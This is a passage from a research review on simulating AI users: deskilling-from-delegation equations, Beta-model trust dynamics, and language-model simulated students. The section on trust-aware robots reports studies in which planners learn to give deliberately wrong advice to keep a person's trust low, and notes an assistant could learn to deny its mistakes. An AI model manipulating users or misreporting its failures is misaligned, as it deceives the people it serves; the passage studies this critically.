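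The outcome of the worked example depends on that ratio. If Δ is 1 instead of 2, the heavier delegator overtakes the AI by the third session and ends up with high skill. If Δ is 0, nobody's skill falls and delegation only slows learning, which is closer to what Wu and colleagues saw in their puzzle-solvers. The equations therefore show what would follow if delegating reduced people's skill and people delegated according to results, but they can't be evidence that AI causes deskilling.

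### Learning from the AI's work

In the main version of the model, people learn nothing from tasks they delegate. This conflicts with the evidence from customer support, where workers who had followed the AI's suggestions seemed faster without it months later. Huang and Vishnoi also analyse a variant in which delegated work pulls the user's skill towards the AI's with strength β. Someone who delegates everything then ends with a skill of

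βa/(β + Δ)

With a = 0.5 and β = Δ = 2, the floor is 0.25. Huang and Vishnoi conclude that learning from AI raises the floor but doesn't remove the low-skill outcome. But that outcome can still be an improvement for a beginner. With a = 0.9, β = 8 and Δ = 2, the floor is 0.72, well above the 0.4 at which both analysts started.

The right value of β probably depends on the task and the kind of help. It might be high for reading a good cover letter and close to zero for copying the answer to a fraction problem. The same term also lowers the skill of anyone more skilled than the AI, which implies that experts get worse by reading mediocre work. That may happen, but it is a separate claim from forgetting through lack of practice and needs its own evidence.

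### One skill and constant feedback

A single skill variable, θ, can't represent an analyst who hands over the arithmetic and gets better at questioning the assumptions behind it. Huang and Vishnoi's two-skill variant lets one skill fade faster than the other, but the user must delegate both to the same degree. The variant therefore can't represent someone who delegates one part of a job and practises another, which some doctors think happens with AI in colonoscopy. It also doesn't separate skill at the task from skill at using the tool.

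The equation for delegation also requires users to know how good each piece of work was. In Jones and colleagues' experiment, people who got no feedback relied about as much on a bad adviser as on a good one. A model of such users would have to make delegation depend on their impression of the AI. In another variant of their model, Huang and Vishnoi give users a fixed misjudgement of the AI's skill, and find that overestimating it makes the low-skill outcome more likely.

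Time away from work is not modelled. Skill changes with the share of tasks delegated, so a month's holiday between two sessions has no effect on it. A simulator of weekly use would need to add forgetting between sessions. It might also need to add overnight recovery, which would be expected if people did worse only because they had missed a warm-up.

Huang and Vishnoi tried eight variants and report two competing outcomes in each, in several cases only from simulations. This suggests that the result doesn't depend on details such as squaring the loss. It is weaker evidence that the result would hold without the two main assumptions, that delegation erodes skill and that people delegate more when the AI does better, because every variant keeps some form of both. The second assumption matters less when the quality of the AI's output depends on the user's skill. If it depended only on that skill,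 the user would do equally well with or without the AI, and the feedback loop would disappear.

### Fitting the equations to people

Huang and Vishnoi say they intend the model to describe qualitative patterns and have not calibrated it to human behaviour. It has an explicit state and an update rule but lacks the human data that the E0 to E4 scale requires for E4. An appendix explains how researchers could supply that data.

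For each session, researchers would record which tasks a person delegated, the loss on every task, and the AI's loss on the same or similar tasks. They would estimate p as the share of tasks delegated, θ as one minus the square root of the average loss on unaided tasks, and a by the same calculation on the AI's losses. They would then fit Δ and κ to the changes between consecutive sessions by least squares, choosing the values that minimize the sum of squared prediction errors.

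People who choose which tasks to do without AI may choose the easy ones, which would make them look more skilled than they are. The appendix therefore recommends selecting those tasks at random. The insurance firm could pick a few forecasts at random each week for the analysts to do alone.

The appendix works through an example with fabricated data. Over four sessions of 50 tasks, a person's delegation rises from 20% to 38% and their skill falls from 0.70 to 0.60, while the AI's skill is 0.80. The method gives a Δ of about 2.4 and a κ of about 4.6, and places the person on the low-skill side from the start. The example demonstrates the arithmetic, but real data from one person would leave both estimates very uncertain because four sessions give only three changes to fit.

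Huang and Vishnoi make three predictions that real data could contradict:

- People who start above the fitted boundary should delegate more and lose skill, while those below it should do the opposite.
- For people near the boundary, small changes in early reliance, such as getting access later, should change the long-term outcome.
- A more capable AI should lower the boundary.

Comparing people who chose to delegate more with those who chose to delegate less would be a weak test of the first prediction, because the groups may have differed from the start. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the non-users probably differed from the users in this way.

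The second prediction is easier to test fairly because the firm can randomly choose half of its trainees to get the assistant in week one and give it to the rest in week five. Everyone would still do a few randomly chosen forecasts alone each week. If the model is right, some early starters near the boundary should keep losing skill long after everyone has the assistant, while similar trainees who started late keep improving. If the two groups' skill levels instead converge over the following months, a simulator could use a simpler rule in which early habits wear off.

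## Models of trust that update after each interaction

In Huang and Vishnoi's equations, users delegate more when the AI does better work than they do. Real users can rarely compare the two so exactly, so they rely on trust, which they build from the successes and failures they notice. Engineers who study teams of people and robots have written equations for this process since at least 1992, partly so that a robot can estimate its partner's trust and use that estimate in its planning. A developer could use the same equations to determine when a simulated user accepts the assistant's work and when she checks it.

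### From questionnaires to equations

Most early studies measured trust once, with a questionnaire at the end of the experiment. Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, call this a "snapshot" view. Two people can report the same trust at the end although one has been gaining trust and the other losing it. Guo and Yang wanted to follow trust from task to task, and they built their model on three regularities from earlier experiments:

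- Trust carries over, so how much someone trusts a robot now depends heavily on how much they trusted it a moment ago.
- Failures usually change trust more than successes do.
- Trust settles as people gain experience with the same robot.

### The Beta model

Guo and Yang represent trust by a Beta distribution, which spreads probability over the values from 0 to 1. Two positive numbers set its shape. One of them, α, adds up a person's good experiences with the robot, and the other, β, adds up the bad ones:

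after a success, α increases by wˢ

after a failure, β increases by wᶠ

expected trust = α / (α + β)

Each person has four parameters: the starting values of α and β and the two gains, wˢ and wᶠ. The starting values determine both how much someone trusts the robot and how easily they change their mind. Starting values of 2 and 2 give the same trust, 0.50, as 20 and 20, but a failure that adds 3 to β lowers trust to 0.29 in the first case and only to 0.47 in the second.

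Suppose the insurance analyst starts with α = β = 2, each correct forecast from the assistant adds 1 to α, and each error adds 3 to β. These numbers are invented.

| What the analyst sees | α | β | Expected trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Ten correct forecasts | 12 | 2 | 0.86 |
| Ten correct forecasts, then an error | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |
| An error | 2 | 5 | 0.29 |
| An error, then ten correct forecasts | 12 | 5 | 0.71 |

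An error at the very start lowers trust by 0.21, and an error after ten correct forecasts lowers it by 0.15. After 100 forecasts, 90 of them correct, another error lowers it by less than 0.02. Trust changes less over time because each new experience is a smaller part of the total.

A failure can change trust less than a success does, even when failures have the larger gain, because someone who already distrusts the assistant has little trust left to lose. With α = 2 and β = 20, a success raises trust by 0.04 and a failure lowers it by 0.01.

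If the AI succeeds with a constant probability r, trust approaches

r·wˢ / (r·wˢ + (1 − r)·wᶠ)

wherever it started. For an assistant that gets 90% of forecasts right, the analyst's trust would settle at 0.75. If trust were her estimate of the chance that a forecast is right, she would underestimate the assistant for ever. But people who rate their trust at 0.75 may not mean that, so the number alone doesn't show that her trust is miscalibrated.

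The formula also depends on the AI staying the same, which Guo and Yang list as a limitation. Suppose that after those 100 forecasts the developer releases a worse version that gets half its forecasts wrong. Under the formula, the analyst's trust would eventually fall to 0.25, but after 20 forecasts from the new version it would still be 0.62. A real analyst would probably react faster to ten errors in 20 forecasts, especially if she knew about the update.

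### Early and late failures

In the table, both sequences end at 0.71 because, when the gains are constant, the final value depends only on the number of successes and failures, not on their order. But an analyst who sees the error first trusts the assistant less during the next ten forecasts, so she probably checks more of them.

The order in which people see a system's correct answers and errors seems to affect their trust, at least when they know the subject. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020) compared people who saw correct answers first with people who saw errors first. Among experienced users, those who saw errors first began with lower trust, which rose slightly but stayed relatively low. Trust changed more among those who saw correct answers first. The Beta model would also predict that the two groups move closer together, but not that a bad start leads to lasting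 distrust. That distrust suggests that experts give early errors extra weight. First impressions didn't have this effect on people without knowledge of the domain, possibly because they couldn't recognise the errors.

In *Improving Trust Estimation in Human-Robot Collaboration Using Beta Reputation at Fine-grained Timescales*, Dagdanov, Andrejević and colleagues (2024) changed the model so that the order of experiences can affect trust. Their model updates trust at every step of a task, using a continuous score for the robot's performance, and gives less weight to older experience. They tested it on one participant, who watched a robot arm carry a tile past an obstacle. In the three tests after which he reported high distrust, their model's estimates were off by 0.2 to 8.9 percentage points, compared with 18 to 19 for a simpler model, a version of Guo and Yang's. The simpler model was closer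 in the other two tests.

Discounting old experience makes recent failures matter more, while the experts seem to have given more weight to early ones. If the analyst's α and β both shrink by 10% before each forecast, ten correct forecasts followed by an error leave her trust at 0.64, while an error followed by ten correct forecasts leaves it at 0.81. To reproduce a lasting bad first impression, a developer would need the opposite adjustment, such as gains that start large and shrink with experience.

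Constant gains also treat all failures alike. *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023) found that users reacted worse when an AI was confident and wrong than when it was unsure and right, and that their lower trust hurt their later performance with it. A simulated chatbot user would therefore need to lose trust by at least two different amounts after failures, with the larger loss following a confident false answer.

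### Predicting a new person's trust

Guo and Yang tested their model on data from an earlier experiment, in which people controlled four simulated drones while looking for threats in the drones' images. The drones also flagged threats, with 70%, 80% or 90% reliability. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials, and the experiment took about an hour.

For each of 39 participants, Guo and Yang estimated the typical range of parameters from the other 38 and then predicted the remaining person's trust ratings. The average error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 for ARMAV, a time-series model that Lee and Moray published in 1992, and 0.139 for OPTIMo, another older model.

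This does test the model on people outside its training data, but the task was easier than simulating them because the model also used each new person's own ratings from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. When it got a rating only every 25 trials, the error rose to 0.085. A simulated user has no real person's ratings to correct it, so its trust could drift further. Guo and Yang also didn't compare their model with the simplest alternative, repeating the person's latest rating. This might have worked well, since most people's ratings varied at first and then settled.

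The comparison also put OPTIMo (the Online Probabilistic Trust Inference Model) at a disadvantage. In *Efficient Collaboration with Trust-Seeking Robots*, Xu (2016) designed it to infer trust from what people do as well as from how the robot performs. It treats trust as a hidden quantity and updates its estimate when a person takes over from the robot, presses a button to report gaining or losing trust, or gives a rating. Each user gets a separately fitted version. Guo and Yang removed the behavioural inputs so that all three models would use only the drones' performance, so the 0.139 is the score for a reduced version of Xu's model.

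Xu collected the data for OPTIMo from 21 roboticists, who supervised a simulated drone in ten sessions of about a minute each. The last five sessions repeated the first five. On the repeats, the roboticists took over from the drone about as often as before, but their trust ratings were noticeably different.

Both projects also found that people differed widely. Most of Guo and Yang's participants behaved roughly as the model predicted, but some people's trust swung up and down throughout, and four almost always reported very low trust however well the drones did. In another of Xu's experiments, people's backgrounds and attitudes explained changes in trust better than the robot's behavior did. That analysis kept 22 explanatory factors for a fairly small dataset, so it may overstate how well they would predict changes in other people's trust. Even so, a developer who gave every simulated analyst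 the average parameters would leave out the people who never come to trust the assistant.

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (Kalluri, 2026) used a weaker check. It compared simulated teams with correlations from a meta-analysis of real studies, such as the correlation between a robot's performance and people's trust in it. Matching these correlations wouldn't establish that a simulated person's trust rises and falls at the right times. The simulation put the factors in roughly the right order of importance, but only four of eight correlations fell within the range found in people. Trust was highest, at 73.2, in a scenario where teams completed just 33.4% of tasks with an unreliable robot. Kalluri interprets this as a sign that trust and performance can diverge, but without human data for that scenario, it could equally be a fault in the model.

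### When a policy learns to keep trust low

A robot can use a model of its partner's trust to choose actions. The robot in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2018) can't observe trust directly, so it estimates trust from what the person does. It then picks actions that reveal or change that trust in ways that help later. When clearing a table, for example, such a robot may start with the plastic bottles and leave the wine glass until its partner seems unlikely to step in.

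This planning requires a second rule, for how trust affects behaviour. *Reverse Psychology in Trust-Aware Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Shi and Yang, 2021) simulates what happens when that rule is wrong. A person and a robot search 15 sites for threats. At each site, the robot scans the area and advises the person whether to wear heavy protective gear, which takes extra time but prevents injury. The paper compares two rules for a person who doesn't follow the advice. Under the "disuse" rule she uses her own judgement, and under the "reverse psychology" rule she does the opposite of what the robot advises.

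Suppose she starts with α = 50 and β = 100, so her trust is 0.33. A success adds 10 to α and a failure adds 20 to β, as in the simulation. Under the reverse psychology rule, she follows advice 33% of the time and does the opposite 67% of the time, so the robot is more likely to get her into the gear by advising her not to wear it. If there is a threat, that advice counts as a failure and her trust falls to 0.29. She is then 71% likely to do the opposite at the next site, so advising her not to wear the gear is even more likely to get her into it. If the robot gave correct advice instead, it would take 15 successes in a row, one at every site, before she followed its advice 67% of the time.

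The best policy under this rule is to give bad advice and keep her trust low. The table gives averages over 10,000 simulated missions with an accurate robot and a person who starts at 0.33. Scores are negative because they count lost time and injuries, so closer to zero is better.

| Rule the robot plans with | How the person behaves | Mission score | Final trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse psychology | Disuse | −809 | 0.22 |
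| Disuse | Disuse | −711 | 0.48 |
| Reverse psychology | Reverse psychology | −768 | 0.22 |
| Disuse | Reverse psychology | −878 | 0.48 |

If people really use their own judgement, planning with the wrong rule worsens the mission's results and halves their final trust. But the last two rows show that a correct rule doesn't prevent manipulation. When people do the opposite of what they are told, the manipulative robot scores better than the honest one. Making a simulated user more realistic therefore isn't enough to prevent manipulation if the developer rewards only task performance.

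Guo and colleagues added a reward for gaining trust, which was largest at the first sites. The reward raised final trust from 0.22 to 0.35 with a simulated person who does the opposite, but worsened the score from −768 to −833. When trust started at 0.67, the reward barely lowered the score. *Reward Shaping for Building Trustworthy Robots in Sequential Human-Robot Interaction* (Guo, Yang and Shi, 2023) later showed how to design such a reward so that task performance falls by less than a chosen amount. This guarantee holds for the simulated person, but for real people only if they behave as the model assumes.

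A robot can also learn this strategy from experience. In *ToP-ToM*, Yu, Serhan and Cangelosi (2023) trained a robot to advise a simulated player in a card game about when to accuse an opponent of cheating. The robot was rewarded only for the team's performance, and it learned to use reverse psychology. However, the researchers had programmed the player to lean towards the opposite of the advice when her trust was low, so the result isn't independent evidence that people are vulnerable to such manipulation.

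Mangalindan, Kandikonda and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery*, fitted a model with hidden trust states to people's choices about whether to let a delivery robot drive itself. After a failure, long explanations were the most effective way to repair trust, but denying the failure was the most effective way to prevent trust from falling. An assistant rewarded only for keeping the trust of a user simulated with this model could therefore learn to deny its mistakes. Calibrated trust would be a better target for the insurance analyst's assistant, with a penalty whenever she accepts a wrong forecast or rejects a right one.

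### Language models in repeated trust games

A developer might avoid choosing gains and rules by having a language model play the person. Researchers have used the trust game, an economics experiment, to test how language models' trust changes over several rounds. A sender starts with 12 points and gives some to a receiver. The gift triples in value, and the receiver chooses how much to return. The game measures trust in another player's generosity, not in an AI's competence, but the sender must still respond to how earlier rounds went.

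*Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (Ou, Eikmans and colleagues, 2025) compared three chatbots with 82 women who had played in an earlier experiment. The chatbots resembled people in a single round, giving away about half of their points, but in a six-round game with the same partner they responded very differently to what they got back.

| Sender | Change in the share sent after the receiver returned 10 percentage points more |
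|---|---|
| People | +14 points |
| ChatGPT-4 | +0.3 |
| Bard | −0.5 |
| Claude | −2.3 |

People rewarded generous partners, while ChatGPT-4 and Bard barely reacted and Claude sent slightly less. The chatbots' responses were also small in a version of the game that could end early on the roll of a die, and some patterns changed. Ou and colleagues therefore describe the occasional signs of adaptation as probably random. Telling ChatGPT-4 to be selfish or unselfish made it adapt more consistently, but as a sender it still changed its gift by less than 2 points.

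Ou and colleagues ran these games between November 2023 and January 2024, and newer models may adapt much better. The set-up may also have weakened the effect, because each chatbot played both sides of several games at once and so never faced an independent partner. Still, these results show that a plausible first move is poor evidence that the sixth will be plausible. The Beta model always raises trust after a success, although it can't hold a conversation.

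A developer also can't rely on a model's forecast of how its character will behave. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 models forecast how much a character would send in each round, then play that character against partners who each returned a fixed amount every round. In most cases, the forecasts got less accurate as they extended from one round to six. The exception was the smallest Llama model, whose error stayed level or fell slightly with the two more generous partners.

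These errors show that a model's description of how someone's trust would change doesn't reliably predict the transition rule it follows when it plays that person. They don't show that the characters were unrealistic, because people also mispredict their own behaviour and the study had no human players for comparison. Mannekote and colleagues suggest that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, might be more consistent, but they didn't test any.

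### From one sitting to several weeks

All of these studies cover short periods. Guo and Yang's test took an hour, Xu's sessions lasted about a minute each, and the language models played six rounds. None of the studies shows that a model can predict the same person's trust a week later, and Guo and Yang call for tests over longer periods. Like the delegation equations, the Beta model has no term for time between sessions. It also updates its trust estimate only after a success or failure, so it would not predict the daily rise in perceived competence that Akbulut and colleagues found.

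Adding forgetting to the model may not change the level of trust. Suppose the analyst finishes one Monday with α = 12 and β = 5, and both values halve by the next. Her trust is still 0.71, but one error would now lower it to 0.52, compared with 0.60 without forgetting. Researchers would miss this difference if they only asked returning users how much they trust the assistant. They would also need to show them an error and measure how far their trust falls.

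These models also leave out skill. Dagdanov and colleagues cite a 2023 model by Williams, Yuh and Jain that links trust to self-confidence, but self-confidence is a poor substitute for skill because an analyst can remain confident while her forecasting gets worse. The delegation equations include skill but not trust. Combining the two kinds of model would matter most where a user needs skill to notice the AI's errors.

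With the gains used earlier, an analyst who notices every error made by a 90% reliable assistant ends up with a trust of 0.75. If her skill fades until she notices only one error in three and counts the rest as successes, her trust rises to 0.91. She then has more reason to hand over work, even though the assistant hasn't improved, and is less likely to find out that she shouldn't. The insurance firm could check for this by planting errors in a few forecasts each month and recording which errors its analysts catch, their trust ratings, and their scores on forecasts they make alone.

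## Simulated students compared with real learners

The trust equations model an analyst's opinion of her assistant, but not whether she can still forecast without it. Education researchers simulated how skill changes with practice long before chatbots existed. They use simulated students to test tutoring programs, try out exam questions and train teachers. Schools and learning websites record who answered which question and when, so these researchers can compare simulated students with real ones more easily than developers of AI assistants can compare simulated users with real users.

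### Knowledge tracing

The earliest simulated students followed hand-written rules, and somebody had to anticipate every mistake a pupil might make. Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla (2025), in *Simulating Students with Large Language Models*, describe how researchers moved from such rules to statistical models. The standard one is Bayesian knowledge tracing, which Corbett and Anderson introduced in 1994. It assumes that a learner either has or hasn't mastered a skill, and estimates which from their right and wrong answers. It has four parameters:

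- the chance that the learner has mastered the skill at the start
- the learning rate, *l*: the chance that someone who hasn't mastered it does so after one exercise
- the slip rate, *s*: the chance that someone who has mastered it answers wrongly
- the guess rate, *g*: the chance that someone who hasn't mastered it answers correctly

If m is the estimated chance of mastery before an answer, the update has two steps:

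after a correct answer, m′ = m(1 − s) / [m(1 − s) + (1 − m)g]

after a wrong answer, m′ = ms / [ms + (1 − m)(1 − g)]

then, in either case, next m = m′ + (1 − m′)l

Suppose a trainee analyst has a 0.40 chance of having mastered seasonal adjustments, with a slip rate of 0.10, a guess rate of 0.20 and a learning rate of 0.10. If she answers a question correctly, updating on the answer raises the estimate to 0.36/0.48 = 0.75. Allowing for learning then adds a tenth of the remaining 0.25, giving 0.775. If she answers incorrectly, the estimate drops to 0.08 and then rises to 0.17.

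In the standard form of the model, a learner who has mastered a skill never loses it, although the model's estimate of that mastery can fall. If 40% of a simulated class start with the skill, 74% have it after eight exercises, and that share stays the same through a long holiday or a year of handing the work to an AI. The model could represent people learning more slowly with an assistant, but not deskilling.

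It would also credit the trainee with answers that the AI supplied. If she copies three correct answers in a row, her estimated mastery goes from 0.40 to 0.99. A tutoring system that moves on once the estimate passes 0.95 would then stop giving her practice in something she may never have done herself.

A developer could correct this if the records showed which answers students gave with help. Suppose the assistant gets 95% of these problems right whoever is asking. A copied answer is then equally likely to be correct whether or not she has mastered the skill, so it gives no information about her mastery, and the first step should leave the estimate at 0.40. How much she learns from copying is a separate question, and the experiments with fractions and cover letters suggest it depends on the task.

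Forgetting is easy to add. If f is the chance of losing a mastered skill between sessions, the second step becomes

next m = m′(1 − f) + (1 − m′)l

An analyst who starts at 0.90, hands over every forecast for eight weeks and learns nothing from them would end at 0.60 if f were 0.05. That value of f is invented, and the real one is hard to find. Psychologists modelled forgetting before knowledge tracing existed. In 1972, Richard Atkinson modelled people learning German vocabulary by treating each word as unlearned, temporarily learned or permanently learned. A temporarily learned word could become unlearned again. Compared with real students who got the words in random order, those who studied them in the order his model recommended did 108% better, and those who chose their own order did 53% better.

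### Teaching policies tuned on simulated students

Atkinson's experiment is an early example of what developers now want to do with simulated users. He fitted a model of the learner to data, used it to find a teaching policy (a rule for choosing what to present next), and tested the policy on people. If the model is wrong, the policy may depend on the model's errors. It will still look good in simulation, because the developer is testing it on the same model used to find it.

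Doroudi, Aleven and Brunskill (2017) warn in *Robust Evaluation Matrix* that such simulations can overestimate how well new teaching methods work. In their own fractions tutor, an adaptive policy that looked better in simulation did no better with real pupils. They propose testing every policy on several student models, including some not used to design it. The insurance firm could do the same with two versions of its assistant. The numbers here are invented scores for unaided forecasts after eight weeks.

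| Assistant | Simulated analyst who loses skill by handing work over | Simulated analyst who learns from worked answers | Simulated analyst who never changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the whole forecast | 45 | 72 | 60 |
| Asks her to try first | 66 | 68 | 60 |

A developer who tested only with the simulated analyst who learns from worked answers would choose the assistant that writes everything. When all three analysts are considered, asking the analyst to try first looks safer, because it loses 4 points in one case and gains 21 in another. The third analyst, who doesn't change, doesn't help the developer choose.

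Even when several models agree that a policy is better, it may not be better for real learners. The same researchers later used the matrix to pick a simple policy that several student models predicted would beat the existing one, but they found no significant difference between the two with real pupils. Afterwards, they noticed that these pupils differed from those in the data behind the models, and that the problems came in a different order. Both differences would be common in tests of an AI assistant, because a new assistant attracts new users and changes what they work on.

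By the end of 2018, researchers had tested similar policies on real learners in about 40 controlled experiments. Most derived the policy from a fitted student model. In 21 experiments, a tuned policy did significantly better than every alternative. Four found a benefit only for weaker students, four had mixed results, ten found no significant difference, and in one the tuned policy did worse.

This record is better than the fractions tutor suggests, but the successes were uneven. Tuned policies won in 11 of 14 experiments on separate facts, such as foreign words, but never beat every alternative when the topics built on one another, as in school maths. Tuned policies helped at least the weaker students in 24 experiments, but 17 of these compared them only with random ordering or other weak alternatives.

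The vocabulary experiments also suggest that the transition rule matters. The two that found no difference had derived their policies from a model without forgetting. Tuning a tutor on simulated students who never forget does not reward it for scheduling revision. The same problem would arise for an assistant tuned on simulated users who can't lose skill, since making them practise would bring no benefit.

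Developers can sometimes evaluate a new policy without simulated students. *Offline Policy Evaluation Across Representations with Applications to Educational Games* (Mandel, Liu and colleagues, 2014) used records of past players to estimate how well new policies would work in a game. If the old version chose at random between two levels and the new policy would always choose the harder one, a developer can estimate the new policy's results from the players who happened to get the harder level, counting each of them twice. Mandel and colleagues then tried the best policies on 2,000 real students, and the learned adaptive policy raised an achievement measure by 32%. That measure depended on completing levels of the game, which isn't the same as learning. The method also works only for choices that the old version sometimes made, so it can't predict what an analyst would do with a feature that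 her assistant has never had.

Longer trials with real pupils are now appearing. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-month school trial that combined a chatbot tutor with an algorithm for choosing practice problems. Pupils whose problems adapted to them scored higher on an unassisted final exam than pupils given a fixed sequence. A simulated student that reproduced this result would be more useful than one that only sounded like a real pupil.

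### Why a language model makes a poor novice

Knowledge tracing can simulate a student's right and wrong answers, but not a conversation about them. Language models can simulate a student who asks questions, gets confused and explains a mistake, but they can usually produce the right answer even when the student they are simulating couldn't.

A model trained to be broadly capable can't "unknow" a method it has learned, so it still draws on expert knowledge when it plays a novice. Yuan and colleagues call this the competence paradox. The model's errors are often surface changes to a correct solution rather than the result of a single misunderstanding. This helps explain why prompted students jump from novice to expert. In GPTeach, the simulator for training teaching assistants, the simulated students sometimes solved the programming problem too quickly.

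A simulated student who learns too easily can mislead whoever is practising or being tested. Yuan and colleagues worry that trainee teachers will learn shallow habits from a simulated student who masters a hard idea after one simple hint. An AI assistant tuned on such students could learn the same habits. This problem is at least as serious for deskilling, where the model has to play an analyst who fails at something she once did well, even though the model can still do it.

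One remedy is to set the limits on a simulated student's knowledge outside the language model. In MATHVC, a simulated maths classroom, each virtual classmate has a structured list of the variables and subtasks they know or misunderstand. A separate controller checks every draft reply and rejects any that refers to a variable missing from the student's list. This suits a maths problem with a handful of variables, but it would be hard to write such a list for everything an insurance analyst knows.

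### Reacting to correction, whatever it says

Do, Sonkar and Sachan (2026), in *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?*, tested whether simulated students respond to the content of feedback. Suppose a pupil works out 82 − 25 as 63, because he subtracts the smaller digit from the larger one in each column. Do and colleagues would give a simulated version of this pupil one of three kinds of feedback:

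- targeted feedback, which addresses his actual mistake by explaining how to borrow from the tens column
- misaligned feedback, which addresses some other plausible mistake that he didn't make
- generic feedback, which says only that the answer is wrong

A pupil with a real misconception should often correct himself after the targeted feedback and seldom after the other two. The Selective Flip Score measures this difference:

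SFS = F_T − ½(F_M + F_G)

F_T, F_M and F_G are the shares of cases in which the simulated student switches to the correct answer after targeted, misaligned and generic feedback, respectively. A student that switches to the correct answer only after targeted feedback scores 1, and one that does so equally often after all three kinds of feedback scores 0.

Do and colleagues tested seven models on two sets of maths problems. These are the results for four of the models on arithmetic problems, with a basic role-playing prompt:

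| Model | Targeted | Misaligned | Generic | SFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3, 4B | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.01 |
| GPT-OSS, 120B | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.02 |

A score near zero could also come from a stubborn student who never changes his answer. Here the rates are high, so the simulated students were reacting to the fact of being corrected, whatever the correction said. Even the larger scores owe little to content. The score can be rewritten as

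SFS = (F_T − F_M) + ½(F_M − F_G)

For the larger Llama model, 0.08 of the 0.10 comes from getting any explanation at all, and only 0.02 comes from getting the right explanation instead of the wrong one.

The models seem to have solved the problem again from their own knowledge. One simulated student corrected himself by pointing out that absolute values can't be negative, although the feedback was about something else. Models that were better at solving the problems scored lower, so a more capable model probably won't fix this by itself. Telling the models to consider whether the feedback was relevant made no meaningful difference, and neither did asking them to explain the wrong answer first. Several explained the misconception convincingly and then abandoned it as soon as the teacher replied.

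The experiment has two weaknesses. The prompt gave the models the wrong answer but not the misconception behind it, so they had to infer the misconception. There were also no real pupils who received the same feedback for comparison. Still, it is hard to believe that 93% of children with a real misconception would recover after hearing only that they were wrong. Some children do spot their mistake when a teacher says "try again", so a perfect score of 1 would probably be unrealistic too.

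Testing an assistant with such a simulated user would make good and bad explanations look equally effective. The test would show no benefit from giving notes on common mistakes to GPT Tutor, the hint-giving chatbot in the Turkish school trial.

Do and colleagues reduced the problem with further training. They generated example replies in which students changed their answer in response to targeted feedback and otherwise kept it, pushed back or stayed confused. Training on these replies raised the small Qwen model's score by 0.555 on the arithmetic problems and by 0.250 on a set of real multiple-choice questions with finer distinctions between misconceptions. The small Llama model's score rose by 0.447 and 0.090, respectively. The improvement partly carried over when they trained on one set and tested on the other.

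However, another language model wrote the example replies, following the researchers' view of how a student should behave. The trained simulators therefore follow a more sensible rule, but nobody has estimated that rule from data on children. They also retain nothing between lessons.

### A simulated school year

*Simulating Human-Like Learning Dynamics with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) simulated 12 months of English grammar lessons for Chinese pupils. This is a different team from the one that proposed the E0 to E4 scale. In their system, LearnerAgent, one language model plays the teacher and a smaller one plays four learners. Three have profiles called Deep, Surface and Lazy, which set out their motivation, confidence and study habits. The fourth, General, has no such profile.

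In each of the first three weeks of a month, the learners study new material, take notes and do 20 exercises, and the teacher then explains the answers. The learners then choose either to summarise their notes and reflect on their mistakes or to take a break. The fourth week ends with a 50-question exam, which includes 15 "trap" questions that look like earlier exercises but have different answers.

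The underlying model stays the same over the year, and only a store of text changes. The store holds each learner's summaries, exam answers, reflections, scores and ratings of their own ability, and the program gives the model the relevant parts at each stage. All four learners' scores tended to rise over the year, with large swings from month to month. The Surface learner did best on questions about the current month's topics, and the Deep learner did best on the traps.

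Yuan, Zhao and colleagues conclude that LearnerAgent aligns well with real scenarios, but they compared it with theories from educational psychology, not with pupils' records. Much of the agreement comes from the prompts, since a simulated learner told to avoid effort will tend to choose a break. The exams are also closer to open-book exams, because the program gives the simulated learners their summaries and past feedback, which include material a real pupil might have forgotten and couldn't look up.

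A 2024 review by Käser and Alexandron found that almost half of the simulated-learner studies published from 2010 to 2019 included no formal validation, according to Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues. LearnerAgent gives a far richer account of learning than those older simulators, but it also lacks formal validation.

### Simulators trained on individual learners

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a separate simulator for each of 60 real people: 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 maths students. One person's records are too few to train a language model, so they first trained a small model on the pooled records of 100 or 200 people in each subject, then trained a copy further on each person's own records.

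They tested two abilities on records kept out of training. *Fidelity* is how well the simulator matches what the person did, such as the move they played or the answer they chose. *Responsiveness* is how often the simulator reaches the correct answer after a tutor's guidance.

| Subject | Fidelity: GPT-5.4 / StudentSim | Responsiveness: GPT-5.4 / StudentSim |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.232 / 0.515 | 0.719 / 0.907 |
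| English writing | 0.514 / 0.562 | 0.595 / 0.642 |
| Maths | 0.612 / 0.638 | 0.710 / 0.918 |

The fidelity scores are good evidence that training a model on someone's records works better than describing that person in a prompt, especially in chess. The chess gain looks smaller when compared with the 0.454 scored by Maia2, an older program that predicts human moves from a player's rating but can't read a tutor's explanation.

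Responsiveness is a weaker test of realism, because Yang and colleagues scored the simulators against the correct answer rather than what the real student did after getting the guidance. A maths simulator that corrects itself 92% of the time is very teachable, but nobody knows whether the real student was. In Do and colleagues' experiment, GPT-OSS switched to the right answer 96% of the time after targeted feedback. That would be excellent responsiveness on Yang and colleagues' test, but it was part of a failure in Do and colleagues' experiment because the model did the same after useless feedback. StudentSim may be more selective, but Yang and colleagues' test can't show this because it includes no misaligned or generic feedback.

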